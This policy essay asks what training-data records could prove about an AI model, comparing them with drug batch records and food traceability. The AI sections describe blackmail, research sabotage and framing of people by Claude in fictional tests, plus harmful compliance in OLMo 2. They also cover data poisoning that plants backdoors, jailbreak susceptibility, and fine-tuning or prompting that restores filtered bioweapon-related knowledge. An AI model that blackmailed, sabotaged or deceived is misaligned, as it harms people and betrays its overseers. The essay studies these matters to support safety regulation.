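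Tracing causes was possible only in Tülu 3, whose developers had released all its post-training data. A language model described each prompt and each answer in the fine-tuning data with ten short phrases. Given a bad answer, the tracing tool finds the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions, then counts the features that the corresponding prompts share.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a user had only asked a question in formal language. Of the 1,000 matches, 831 came from prompts with formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, with 85 per cent of those uses in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also attributed other companies' models to its own developer. Murray and colleagues traced this to 220 of the 940,000 prompts, which trained it to name its developer.

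Retraining confirmed one cause. Tülu 3 rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, apparently because about 250 examples had trained it to reject false claims with the same wording, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. Models trained with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accepted true claims, made the error less often. An auditor would probably have approved all 250 examples, since each answer was correct.

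The other study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), concerns a safety problem. OLMo 2 refused to write false information about a competitor, but agreed if the user added a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The model had picked up this habit during preference training. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared two differences in activations:

behaviour = activations on the answer after preference training − activations on the answer before it

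training pair = activations on the accepted answer − activations on the rejected answer

They averaged the first difference over 150 prompts and ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely each pair's own difference matched the direction of that average. In many of the top pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and training again cut the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78 per cent but slightly reduced mathematics performance.

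Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and the best result came from removing the data from the four worst, which cut the behaviour by 84 per cent. A record of which model wrote each answer would therefore have been very useful to an investigator, although she would still have needed the ranking to know which four to remove.

Once Xiao and Aranguri had built their probe, ranking the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that read every pair. *Concept Influence* (2026) helps explain why the cheap method works. It uses influence functions to estimate how training data affects a concept inside the model, rather than one output, and shows that simple probes approximate the result more than ten times faster. Retraining to confirm the cause is the expensive part, and Chen and colleagues point out that all of this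 happens after somebody has trained the faulty model.

Tracing a fault back to pretraining is less certain. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) identified features inside models that narrow, harmful fine-tuning strengthens. Amplifying a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers then searched one million web documents for the same features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Such stories are a plausible origin of the features, but finding similar text is weaker evidence than training a model without it would provide.

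### Keeping weapons knowledge out

Training a model without a class of text is expensive, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for text about biological threats in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To avoid working with dangerous material, they tested the models on facts about virology and laboratory methods that are harmless in themselves but related to making a weapon.

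The filter used a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on these subjects. Its strict version removed every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of mid-training documents. A milder version sent the flagged mid-training documents to a classifier and removed only 4.96 per cent. The researchers replaced what they removed, so every model trained on the same amount of text.

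Filtered models did no better than chance on a test that scored each possible answer separately, and their general knowledge outside biology did not noticeably decline. The more important question was whether someone could restore the removed knowledge, since anyone can try this on a model whose weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the 24,453 documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the models still resisted relearning it. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

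Machine unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge or stop using it, is much less durable than filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a related method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects. Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering at first, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid it. Earlier safeguards of this kind failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, probably because they hide knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model never learned it.

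Even so, 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text would be the harder part, since the documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make.

An attacker can avoid retraining by putting the information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and both filtered and unfiltered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Filtering removes facts, but a model learns to read and reason from the rest of its data, so it can still use a fact in the prompt. A model with a search tool could find the abstract itself. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering. However, none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that supplied the information.

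Commercial developers also filter training data. In August 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which it used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models on the rest. On a test of such knowledge, the margin by which the models beat guessing fell by 33 per cent, without a significant loss on ordinary tasks. The fall in raw accuracy was smaller. On four-option questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent, a fall from 34 to 31 per cent would reduce the margin by that much. Anthropic has since studied an alternative that confines dual-use knowledge to separate modules that a developer can switch on or off.

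O'Brien and colleagues note that several developers have said they filter the pretraining data of their released models, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the filtering was thorough.

### Text about how AI behaves

Filtering is less reliable when the target is a tendency rather than a body of facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than models trained with it. They suspect that a model may need examples of bad conduct to learn to avoid it, but can't work out precise laboratory facts it never saw.

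*Alignment Pretraining*, by Cameron Tice and colleagues, tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. The researchers trained four models of the same size as O'Brien's. The first saw the usual amount of writing about AI. For the second, they removed most of that writing and stories about evil machines, together about 9 per cent of the data. For the other two, they added synthetic documents about an AI facing a difficult choice, which made up about 1 per cent of each model's tokens. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. All four models then answered thousands of questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The researchers had written the synthetic documents to match some of these questions and held out the rest.

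| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Usual amount, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Usual amount, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The last two datasets are another pair that could have identical public summaries, because the same language models wrote the documents in both, on the same subjects and in nearly the same quantity.

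The benefit remained after post-training. With a system prompt that called for good behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on the usual data. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up better behaved than the one trained on the usual data, so banning such text would not have made the final model safer in this case. The experiment used small models, one training run for each dataset, and questions with only two answers, so it is weak evidence of how a more capable model would act over a long task.

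### Examples of good conduct

Anthropic has tried a similar approach on its commercial models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing engineers, sabotaging research or framing people for crimes in fictional tests. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on several datasets and measured how often it did these things.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
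|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

In the first two datasets, the AI faced the same kind of temptation and always resisted it. The responses differed mainly in whether the AI discussed its values, and the misalignment rate differed by a factor of five.

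Training on scenarios like the tests also made the tests less informative, because it lowered the scores without reducing misalignment in separate audits. A regulator who saw only those scores would have been misled. Training on the advice data gave better results on a broader assessment, even though that data was much less like the tests. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

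Earlier training can also change what a model learns from fine-tuning, as it did with the rubber-duck character. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a developer's rules for its model, then fine-tuned them identically. The models could adopt different values depending on which rules the documents discussed.

These results show that the right data can improve behaviour, sometimes in situations far from those it describes. But in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was summarising experience rather than reporting an experiment, but Anthropic can see all of its own training data. The statement also fits what Kutasov and colleagues saw in Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training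 on scenarios similar to the blackmail tests, the model almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar scenarios. If Anthropic can't reliably tell from its data how far good behaviour will extend, an outside auditor with the same data is unlikely to do better.

### What a law could require

The evidence best supports a rule requiring developers to keep a defined class of technical information out of every stage of training. Such a rule would limit what a model knows but not what it can do with a search tool or a helpful prompt, so it would need to come with controls on both.

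The rule would also need a definition that an auditor can apply. "Documents containing at least two terms from this list" is easy to check but would exclude many legitimate biology documents. "Documents that would help someone make a weapon" is closer to the rule's aim, but experts will disagree about individual papers.

Checking compliance requires access to the individual training examples. A summary can't show that something is absent, and a random sample of the size China requires could easily miss rare documents. Screening all the data by computer is more practical. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data in a day and a half on 80 processors, and at that rate filtering Olmo 3's pretraining data would take about 16 days.

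The auditor would also need some assurance that the data she screened was the data the developer used. A small undeclared addition could escape the available checks, but a few overlooked papers would probably add little to a model's knowledge, since the filtered models resisted two passes through about 150 million tokens of relevant text. She can also test the finished model by asking it questions and trying to fine-tune the knowledge back in.

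A similar rule for dispositions, such as a ban on training data that encourages deception, would have much less evidence to support it. A few hundred examples can create an unwanted behaviour, as they did in Tülu 3, so even a filter that catches nearly all such data could miss the examples responsible. Other unwanted behaviours don't come from a small set of examples that could be removed. The text that causes them may also look harmless, and removing text that looks harmful can make a model less safe.

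For dispositions, the law could more usefully require developers to keep their post-training data, a record of which model wrote each example, and the model versions from before and after each stage. Xiao and Aranguri needed all of these to trace and correct OLMo 2's fault. The Allen Institute had published these materials, but a commercial developer could give them to an investigator privately.

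## What pharmaceutical batch records prove about a medicine

Drug manufacturers already have to keep the kind of records that an investigator would want from an AI developer. In the United States, a manufacturer must record which lots of each ingredient went into a batch of tablets, who weighed them, and how the batch did in tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, can inspect these records. If they are in order, a patient can reasonably expect the tablets to work, but that expectation rests on a lot of evidence outside the records, and most of that evidence has no equivalent for AI models.

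### The recipe and the record of using it

The rules in eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* date from 1978 and require two main documents for every drug.

The master production record is the recipe for a medicine, giving the weight of every ingredient, the manufacturing instructions, the tests to perform and the expected yield. One person prepares and signs it, and a second independently checks and signs it. The eCFR's *Master production and control records* also requires it to state how far the actual yield can depart from the expected yield before the manufacturer has to investigate.

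A batch record describes how one batch of a medicine was made from its recipe, the master record. eCFR's *Batch production and control records* requires each batch record to include a checked copy of the master record, the dates, the equipment, the lot of each ingredient, the weights, the test results, the yield, and the names of the people who performed and checked each significant step.

The manufacturer gives every lot of an ingredient its own code and keeps the lot out of production until the quality control unit releases it. The manufacturer must run at least one identity test on each ingredient. For purity and strength, it can rely on the supplier's analysis if it periodically checks that the supplier's results are reliable. Inventory records must also let someone trace each lot of an ingredient to every batch that contains it.

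Suppose a factory makes 100,000 painkiller tablets, each weighing 400 mg and containing 250 mg of active ingredient. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Master record | Batch record |
|---|---|---|
| Active ingredient | 25 kg | 25.0 kg from lot A-1172, weighed by one person and checked by another |
| Other ingredients | 15 kg | 15.0 kg from lots F-310 and L-88 |
| Mixing | 20 minutes | Mixer 4, 3 March, 09:10 to 09:30 |
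| Strength of the mixture | 95 to 105% of target | 98% at the top, 101% in the middle, 100% at the bottom |
| Average tablet weight | 392 to 408 mg | 401 mg |
| Yield | 97 to 101% of 100,000 tablets | 98,200 tablets, or 98.2% |
| Active ingredient per tablet, tested before release | 237.5 to 262.5 mg | 249 mg |

Before a batch leaves the factory, the quality control unit reviews the whole record. eCFR's *Production record review* requires a thorough investigation of any unexplained discrepancy or failed test, even if the batch has already been distributed. The investigation must extend to other batches and products that the same problem may have affected.

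The record can reveal mistakes that the final test misses. Suppose a worker added only 23 kg of the active ingredient. The mixture would weigh 38 kg instead of 40, and each tablet would contain about 242 mg, which is within the limits. But 38 kg makes at most 95,000 tablets, a yield of 95 per cent. That is below the minimum, so the manufacturer would have to find out why.

### How a record of steps becomes evidence about a tablet

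By itself, a batch record shows only that people followed a recipe, which could be a bad one. The record is evidence about the medicine because the manufacturer has separately shown that the recipe works.

Part of this is process validation. The manufacturer must validate any step that could make the product vary, such as mixing. It does this by making several batches the same way and checking that they all meet the same limits. After that, the entry "mixer 4, 20 minutes" in a batch record is good evidence that the powder is evenly mixed, because powder mixed that way has been even before.

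The product also has a numerical specification. eCFR's *Testing and release for distribution* requires the manufacturer to test every batch against it before release, checking the identity and strength of each active ingredient, and to reject any batch that fails. The manufacturer must also establish that its test methods are accurate.

Testing can't replace validation, because measuring a tablet's contents usually destroys it. If 1 per cent of the tablets were faulty, a sample of 20 would include a faulty one only about 18 per cent of the time. For the untested tablets, the manufacturer relies on the process having worked as it did before.

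Batch records don't show whether 250 mg of a drug relieves pain. Clinical trials test that by giving the drug to patients and comparing them with patients who didn't get it. A chemist who measures 249 mg in a tablet can infer something about the patient only because trials have already linked that dose to its effects. An AI auditor with a perfect record of the training data is like a chemist who knows exactly what is in the tablet but has no trials linking its contents to their effects.

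### Heparin: an honest record could miss the adulterant

Heparin is a blood thinner made mostly from pig intestines. In 2007 and 2008, heparin from China reached American patients mixed with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a synthetic chemical. A pig disease had cut the supply of heparin, and its price more than doubled between May and November 2007. According to Pew's *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012), OSCS cost about a hundredth as much to make as heparin. The FDA believes that somebody added it to make money.

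The standard test measured how well a sample slowed clotting. According to *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019), the test assumed that a contaminated sample would be weaker and would fail. But the adulterant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), also slows clotting, so the adulterated heparin passed. A manufacturer could have filled in every line of its batch record truthfully, with a real lot number, the right weight and a passing test result. Checking the yield wouldn't have revealed the OSCS either, because it replaced heparin gram for gram.

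The problem came to light because patients had severe allergic reactions during dialysis, which US health agencies began receiving reports of in January 2008. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes what followed. Within about two days, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspected heparin from one company, Baxter. CDC researchers later compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that hadn't, and found a significant association between the reactions and Baxter's heparin. Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January and nearly all its heparin on 29 February. The FDA didn't identify the contaminant until 17 March, ten weeks after the first report.

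Lot numbers let Baxter recall specific products, but neither Baxter nor the FDA ever found the source of the contamination. Small workshops had extracted the crude heparin, and dealers had pooled it into larger lots before selling it. Two of these dealers refused to give the FDA full access, and one of them wouldn't show inspectors its laboratory or records.

Earlier checks had been limited. Pew notes that Baxter began buying from its Chinese plant in 2004 but didn't audit it until 2007. The FDA had approved the plant without inspecting it, partly because officials confused it with another site in their database.

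Reports of patient deaths were also incomplete. Of the 94 heparin-associated death reports that GAO reviewed, only 13 gave a lot number. For most of the deaths, the FDA therefore couldn't tell whether the patient had received contaminated heparin, and many of the patients were already very sick. Published death tolls still differ. Devlin and colleagues give more than 100 for North America, while *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81.

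In 2008, Baxter's supplier tested its older heparin and found OSCS as far back as 2006, which showed roughly when the contamination began. Such testing is possible only if someone has kept the old material. US rules require manufacturers to keep a sample of each lot of active ingredient for a year after the last product containing it expires. The sample must be at least twice the amount needed for a full set of tests. I think AI regulators should copy this rule before most of the others, because researchers keep discovering new ways for data to affect a model, and a developer that has deleted its training data can't check for them.

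Since October 2009, the US standard has required two more tests that confirm the sample is heparin and check for OSCS. Devlin and colleagues warn that tests aimed at this contaminant may offer little protection against a different one.

### Ranbaxy: the records were false

On 13 May 2013 Ranbaxy USA, a subsidiary of an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to seven felonies. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* lists three counts under US drug law and four of knowingly making false statements to the FDA. The company agreed to pay $150 million in the criminal case and $350 million to settle civil claims. Under US law, a drug is "adulterated" if its manufacturer didn't follow the production rules, so prosecutors don't have to show that the tablets were defective.

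The false statements were about stability tests, which show how long a drug lasts in storage. Ranbaxy had tested some antibiotics weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. It had also run tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart.

Suppose a drug loses 1 per cent of its strength every three months. Tests run on schedule at three, six and nine months give 99, 98 and 97 per cent. If somebody runs all three in the ninth month, the results are 97, 97 and 97, and the drug appears to have stopped decaying. Ranbaxy also kept samples in a refrigerator before testing them, and did not tell the FDA. Cold slows most chemical decay, so this could make a drug look more durable than it would be in a bathroom cabinet.

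The government had made more serious findings the year before, separate from the guilty plea. In *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*, the Department of Justice said the company had backdated tests and submitted results for samples that didn't exist.

US rules guard against this in several ways. Workers must document production steps as they perform them, and record and justify any departure from the procedure. Only authorised staff may change computer records. Laboratories must keep the complete data from every test, including graphs and instrument readings, which are harder to invent than a single number. Inspectors can see and copy the records at the plant. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements Records and Reports*, they can also see any investigation into how a problem affected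 related batches.

These defences worked slowly. Ranbaxy's consultants had told the company about violations in 2003 and 2005. FDA inspectors found incomplete testing records at one plant in 2006 and at another in 2006 and 2008. But the problems came to light largely through a whistleblower's lawsuit filed in 2007, according to Jamaica Observer's *Drug manufacturer agrees to US$500 million penalty* (2013). The whistleblower, former Ranbaxy executive Dinesh Thakur, received about $48.6 million, roughly a fifth of the federal government's share of the civil settlement. He could claim it because government health programmes had paid for the drugs.

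The court order required Ranbaxy to hire outside auditors and set up an office of data reliability, but FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* shows that the agency later barred two more of the company's plants from supplying the US market, in September 2013 and January 2014.

Nobody knows whether the drugs hurt anyone, and the federal allegations didn't include any such harm. False records make the evidence for a product's quality unreliable, but they don't prove that the product is bad.

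I expect an AI developer's false records to come to light in much the same way, because outsiders have few good ways to check them. An engineer who knows that a record is wrong could say so, and a reward like Thakur's would give her a reason to take the risk.

### The nearest equivalents for a model

Most of what a drug manufacturer records has some counterpart in AI training.

| Drug manufacture | Nearest counterpart for a model | Situation today |
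|---|---|---|
| Master record | Planned data mix, code and settings | Developers need these to train at all, and Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires a description of the main choices |
| Lot numbers of ingredients | A hash for each version of each dataset | Cheap to produce, but the EU and California disclosure rules don't require it |
| Batch record | Training log and saved checkpoints | The Allen Institute publishes checkpoints, but most commercial developers don't |
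| In-process tests | Tests of checkpoints during training | Common, with limits that developers set for themselves |
| Yield | Count of tokens and computing time used | A weak check |
| Process validation | Repeated training runs with the same recipe | Practical only for small models and short stages |
| Release tests | Evaluations before release | Common, but with few agreed pass marks |
| Investigation of other batches | Searching other models' data for the cause of a fault | The EU and California disclosure rules don't require it |
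| Reserve samples | Stored training data and checkpoints | The EU and California disclosure rules don't require it |
| Clinical trials | Evidence that a test score predicts harm in use | Mostly missing |

An AI training record could be better than a batch record in one respect, because an auditor can check it by repeating a stretch of the model's training, as in proof of training data. Nobody can repeat the mixing of a batch from 2005 and expect to get the same tablets. If Ranbaxy's inspectors had been able to do a similar check, they would soon have found that the test results were invented.

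The yield check works much less well for training data. A missing 2 kg of powder leaves a batch 2 kg short, but a model's weights take up the same space whether its developer trained it on 5 trillion tokens or 6 trillion. An auditor could compare the declared number of tokens with the computing time. But if a developer added 0.3 per cent of undeclared data to a run like Olmo 3's, which took about 47 days, training would take about three and a half hours longer, a delay that one hardware failure could also cause.

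Testing training data has the same weakness that the heparin case exposed in testing drug ingredients. In the subliminal learning experiments, lists of numbers passed a filter and still changed the next model's preferences, because the filter, like the clotting test, checked for the wrong property. The heparin case also suggests that knowing the source is useful only if somebody can inspect it. Baxter knew which plant it was buying from, but the investigators it sent to workshops further up the supply chain in 2008 couldn't get in.

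### A single batch with no specification

The biggest difference is that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is in effect a single batch. A drug company makes the same tablet repeatedly, so it can learn how much its batches vary. An AI developer usually runs a full pretraining recipe once, at great cost, and changes the recipe for the next model, so it has no earlier batches from the same process to compare with.

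Experiments on small models suggest that batches would vary a lot. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, changing only the random seed affected which jailbreaks the models failed on. In another study, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. If the limit had been 0.8, the same recipe would have produced one batch that passed and one that failed.

A model is like a single batch in which every copy of the weights is identical, so an evaluator can test the actual product without destroying it, and her findings apply to every copy. But people can ask a model almost anything, so she can test only a sample of the possible questions, much as a drug tester samples tablets. Her tests won't reveal a backdoor unless they include its trigger.

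The other big difference between medicines and AI models is the specification. A painkiller has a stated dose for a stated use, and "between 237.5 and 262.5 mg" means the same thing to everyone who measures it. A general-purpose model has no single use, and companies that build on it add their own system prompts. People who want AI regulated like medicines have to define an equivalent of the 250 mg dose for a model.

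China has come closest to an answer by setting pass marks for a model's responses and refusals. A regulator would learn more from these marks if someone had also run the equivalent of a clinical trial to measure how much harm passing and failing models do when people use them.

A specification seems more achievable for a single narrow hazard. For example, a regulator could require that a model do no better than chance on a fixed test of knowledge related to biological weapons, even after a stated amount of fine-tuning on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models came close to meeting such a standard. The test wouldn't cover deception or sycophancy, but two laboratories could run it and agree on the result.

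Developers could also validate single steps, even if they can't validate the whole process. Drug manufacturers validate both, and US rules specifically require them to validate sterilisation. A developer could validate a data filter by planting 1,000 marked documents in a copy of its data and counting how many the filter removes. This test would cost very little compared with training a model, and the developer could repeat it whenever the filter changed.

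A filter that removes 99 per cent of its target might be good enough for dangerous biology papers but not for poisoned documents. If an attacker plants 25,000 of them and the filter misses 1 per cent, the remaining 250 would have been enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

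## What food traceability records prove about a food

A food traceability record mostly shows who handled the food and where it went, whereas a drug's batch record describes how the manufacturer made the drug. Training data laws also require more information about sources than about effects, so food law helps show how much such information can prove.

### Tracing suppliers and tracing lots

Since 2005, Article 18 of the EU's general food law, Regulation 178/2002, has required every food business to be able to tell the authorities who supplied each food or ingredient and which businesses bought its products. This rule is known as "one step back, one step forward". Nobody has to keep a record of the whole chain, so an investigator who starts at a supermarket must go from one supplier to the next, and a single business with missing records can end the search.

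Article 18 also doesn't require a business to link what it bought to what it sold. A salad factory that bought lettuce from five farms in a week could name all five without knowing whose lettuce was in a particular bag. The EU has stricter rules for some foods, including beef. The public summary of training data is about as detailed as the records Article 18 requires, because a developer that names Common Crawl identifies a supplier but not the pages it took.

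The US rule requires records of individual lots. Congress asked for it in section 204 of the Food Safety Modernization Act, and the FDA issued it in November 2022 for a list of foods that includes leafy greens. According to the FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*, businesses must record "key data elements" at each "critical tracking event". For lettuce, these events are harvesting, cooling, initial packing, shipping, receiving and transformation (changing the food or its packaging, for example by mixing or repacking it).

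The first packer gives each lot a traceability lot code, and every later record must include it. After that, only a business that transforms the food may normally assign a new code. Farms must keep a map with the coordinates of each field. During an outbreak, the FDA can demand the relevant records as a sortable spreadsheet, usually within 24 hours.

Nobody has to comply with the Food Traceability Rule yet. The original date was 20 January 2026, but the FDA proposed moving it to 20 July 2028, and Congress has told the agency not to enforce the rule before then. According to *Identifying Additional Flexibilities*, an FDA discussion paper on tracking food by the lot, the reason is that businesses said three years wasn't long enough, and even the few that were nearly ready needed accurate data, such as lot codes, from suppliers and other partners that weren't.

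This is the latest of several delays. According to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Delays FSMA 204 Traceability Rule Compliance Date by 30 Months*, Congress told the FDA to propose the rule by January 2013. The agency missed that deadline, a consumer group sued, and a court ordered the FDA to propose the rule by September 2020.

### Following one lot of lettuce

Suppose a farm sends lettuce from one field to a processor, which shreds it for restaurants. The codes and quantities below are invented.

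| Event | What happens | Lot code in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting and cooling | Workers cut and chill the lettuce | None yet |
| Initial packing | The farm packs 400 crates | G-07 |
| Shipping and receiving | A processor takes delivery | G-07 |
| Transformation | The processor shreds 100 of the crates with 300 from two other farms | S-51, with a link to G-07, H-12 and K-03 |
| Shipping and receiving | A distribution centre stores the boxes | S-51 |
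| Shipping and receiving | A restaurant takes ten boxes | S-51 |

If a customer falls ill after eating at that restaurant, investigators can trace lot S-51 to three farm lots, any of which could be the source. Suppose a second customer falls ill after eating at a restaurant that received lot S-60, which the processor made from G-07, M-02 and P-19. G-07 is the only farm lot used in both S-51 and S-60, so investigators know which field to visit first.

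The records also work in the other direction. If the processor spread the 400 crates of G-07 evenly over four production lots of 400 crates each, a recall has to cover all 1,600 crates, because nobody can separate one farm's leaves from the rest once the lettuce is shredded and mixed.

When a warehouse stores several lots in the same place, the boxes stay sealed and keep their codes, but staff may lose track of which box went to which restaurant. Distribution centres have told the FDA that they would have to scan every case to track this, which might cost too much. Some want to record a range of possible codes instead. The FDA is also considering whether the centres could infer the codes from the order in which stock came in, and list any other codes that might be in the shipment.

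A range of codes makes the records less useful. Suppose the second restaurant's record lists "S-60 or S-61", and S-61 contains lettuce from H-12. H-12 was also in S-51, so investigators have two possible sources. With enough patients they could probably still tell the two apart, so exact codes matter most early in an outbreak, when there are few cases to compare.

FMI (2026), which represents food retailers, argues that the traceability requirements would be too expensive for many firms and do little for public health, and that the statute bars the FDA from requiring "product tracking to the case level". Marler (2026), a lawyer for outbreak victims, argues in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11* that the lot code is the only part of the rule that speeds up an investigation. Congress has told the FDA to look for more flexibility on lot codes, and Marler expects the next funding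 bill, due by 11 December, to settle whether that instruction stands. Beach (2026) reports in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* that the FDA also plans to exempt certain restaurants and some small businesses.

### Following one web page into a model

Suppose a teacher posts a page explaining fractions, another website copies it, and a crawler collects both. The developer's deduplication software then keeps the copy and deletes the teacher's original. If the developer records only the copy's address and the teacher later asks for her work to be withdrawn, the developer will find no record of her page. Food traceability records don't have this problem because food suppliers don't remove duplicates.

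Next, the developer shuffles the page in with billions of others and perhaps repeats it several times. Like sealed boxes mixed in a warehouse, the pages can still be traced as long as each keeps an identifier.

Rewriting text with a model is more like shredding food. When the Olmo team had Qwen3 rewrite mathematical web pages for CraneMath, the wording changed, so a search for a sentence from the original page might find nothing. Under a rule like the American one, each rewritten page would get a new code linked to the original page and, ideally, to the model and prompt.

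The retailers' complaint about cost doesn't apply to training data, because a developer's software already reads every page, while a warehouse has to pay somebody to scan each case. The Olmo team had 38.8 billion web pages before deduplication. A 16-byte identifier for each would take up about 620 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

Synthetic text written from scratch is harder to trace. If a model writes a new lesson on fractions, the teacher's page may have contributed to it, along with everything else in the model's training data. The developer can record which model wrote the lesson, but that only traces the lesson to trillions of tokens, much as a bag of salad's records would be of little help if they listed every farm in the country.

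### Horsemeat in beef products

Complete records can still be wrong about what is in the food. On 15 January 2013, Ireland's food safety authority announced that it had found horse DNA in beefburgers (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Horsemeat fraud in the food chain*, 2013). The labels described the burgers as 100 per cent beef (Farming News, *5 percent of EU tests positive for horsemeat*). The authority had tested 27 burger products and found horse DNA in ten. Most of the ten had only traces, but in one burger sold by Tesco, the horsemeat came to about 29 per cent of the beef content.

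EU countries then tested products, mainly in shops. Food Manufacture's *EC horsemeat tests reveal 5% horse DNA contamination* (2013) reports that 193 of 4,144 tests (4.66 per cent) found horse DNA. Separate tests of horsemeat found phenylbutazone, a banned veterinary painkiller that a DNA test can't detect, in 16 of 3,115 samples.

Businesses could have complied with Article 18 throughout the fraud, because it requires them to know who sold them the meat, and a buyer can record its supplier correctly even when the label on the box is false. French investigators later traced the horsemeat in some ready meals back through traders to slaughterhouses in Romania, which had sold it as horse. Someone later in the supply chain had relabelled it as beef. In 2019 a Paris court convicted a Dutch trader and a former manager of a French meat company over the fraud.

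The DNA tests detected the fraud but couldn't show where the horsemeat had entered the supply chain. The invoices helped investigators trace it, but nobody would have known to look without the tests. Training records can likewise help trace the source of a fault once somebody has found it in a model, as with OLMo 2's harmful answers.

When EU countries repeated the tests in 2014, only 0.61 per cent of 2,622 tests found horse DNA, according to the European Commission. The threat of more tests may have deterred fraud, but the scandal had also made buyers more careful, and the countries may have sampled a different mix of products.

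### Nutrition labels that nobody checks

Shen and colleagues describe how poorly US authorities have enforced nutrition labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In random samples from 1994, the FDA found that 48 per cent of products had inaccurate labels for vitamins A and C. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture both later stopped checking labels by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

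The 48 per cent figure covers only two vitamins, but it shows that a detailed, standard, compulsory form can be wrong very often when nobody checks it. Nutrition labels are also much easier to check than training data disclosures. Anyone can buy a carton of juice and send it to a laboratory, but someone who buys access to a model doesn't get any of its training data.

Private lawsuits haven't made up for the lack of official checks. American consumers can't sue under federal law over a false nutrition label, though they can try state law. Competitors can sue over deceptive claims, as the juice company POM Wonderful did over a Coca-Cola drink advertised as containing pomegranate.

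California's AB 2013 is likely to have similar problems. Shen and colleagues point out that a private party would have to show that the failure to disclose caused a financial loss. A novelist whose book a developer used without permission might have lost money because of the training, but she would struggle to show that the missing disclosure caused any loss. The state can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but an honest disclosure could expose the developer to a far more expensive copyright case. A developer considering only money might therefore prefer to risk the penalty.

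### Recalling lettuce

The largest US outbreak of Cyclospora, an intestinal parasite, happened in the summer of 2026. FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) reports 12,883 confirmed cases in 21 states, 570 hospitalizations and two deaths.

Officials discovered the outbreak because people fell ill, not through a food record or a food test. Michigan officials looked at the ingredients 190 patients had eaten at Taco Bell, and 90 per cent of the patients reported eating iceberg lettuce. That alone is fairly weak evidence, because Taco Bell puts lettuce in many of its dishes. But the FDA also traced deliveries back from the restaurants where patients had eaten and found a common supplier, Taylor Farms de Mexico, which announced a recall on 17 July.

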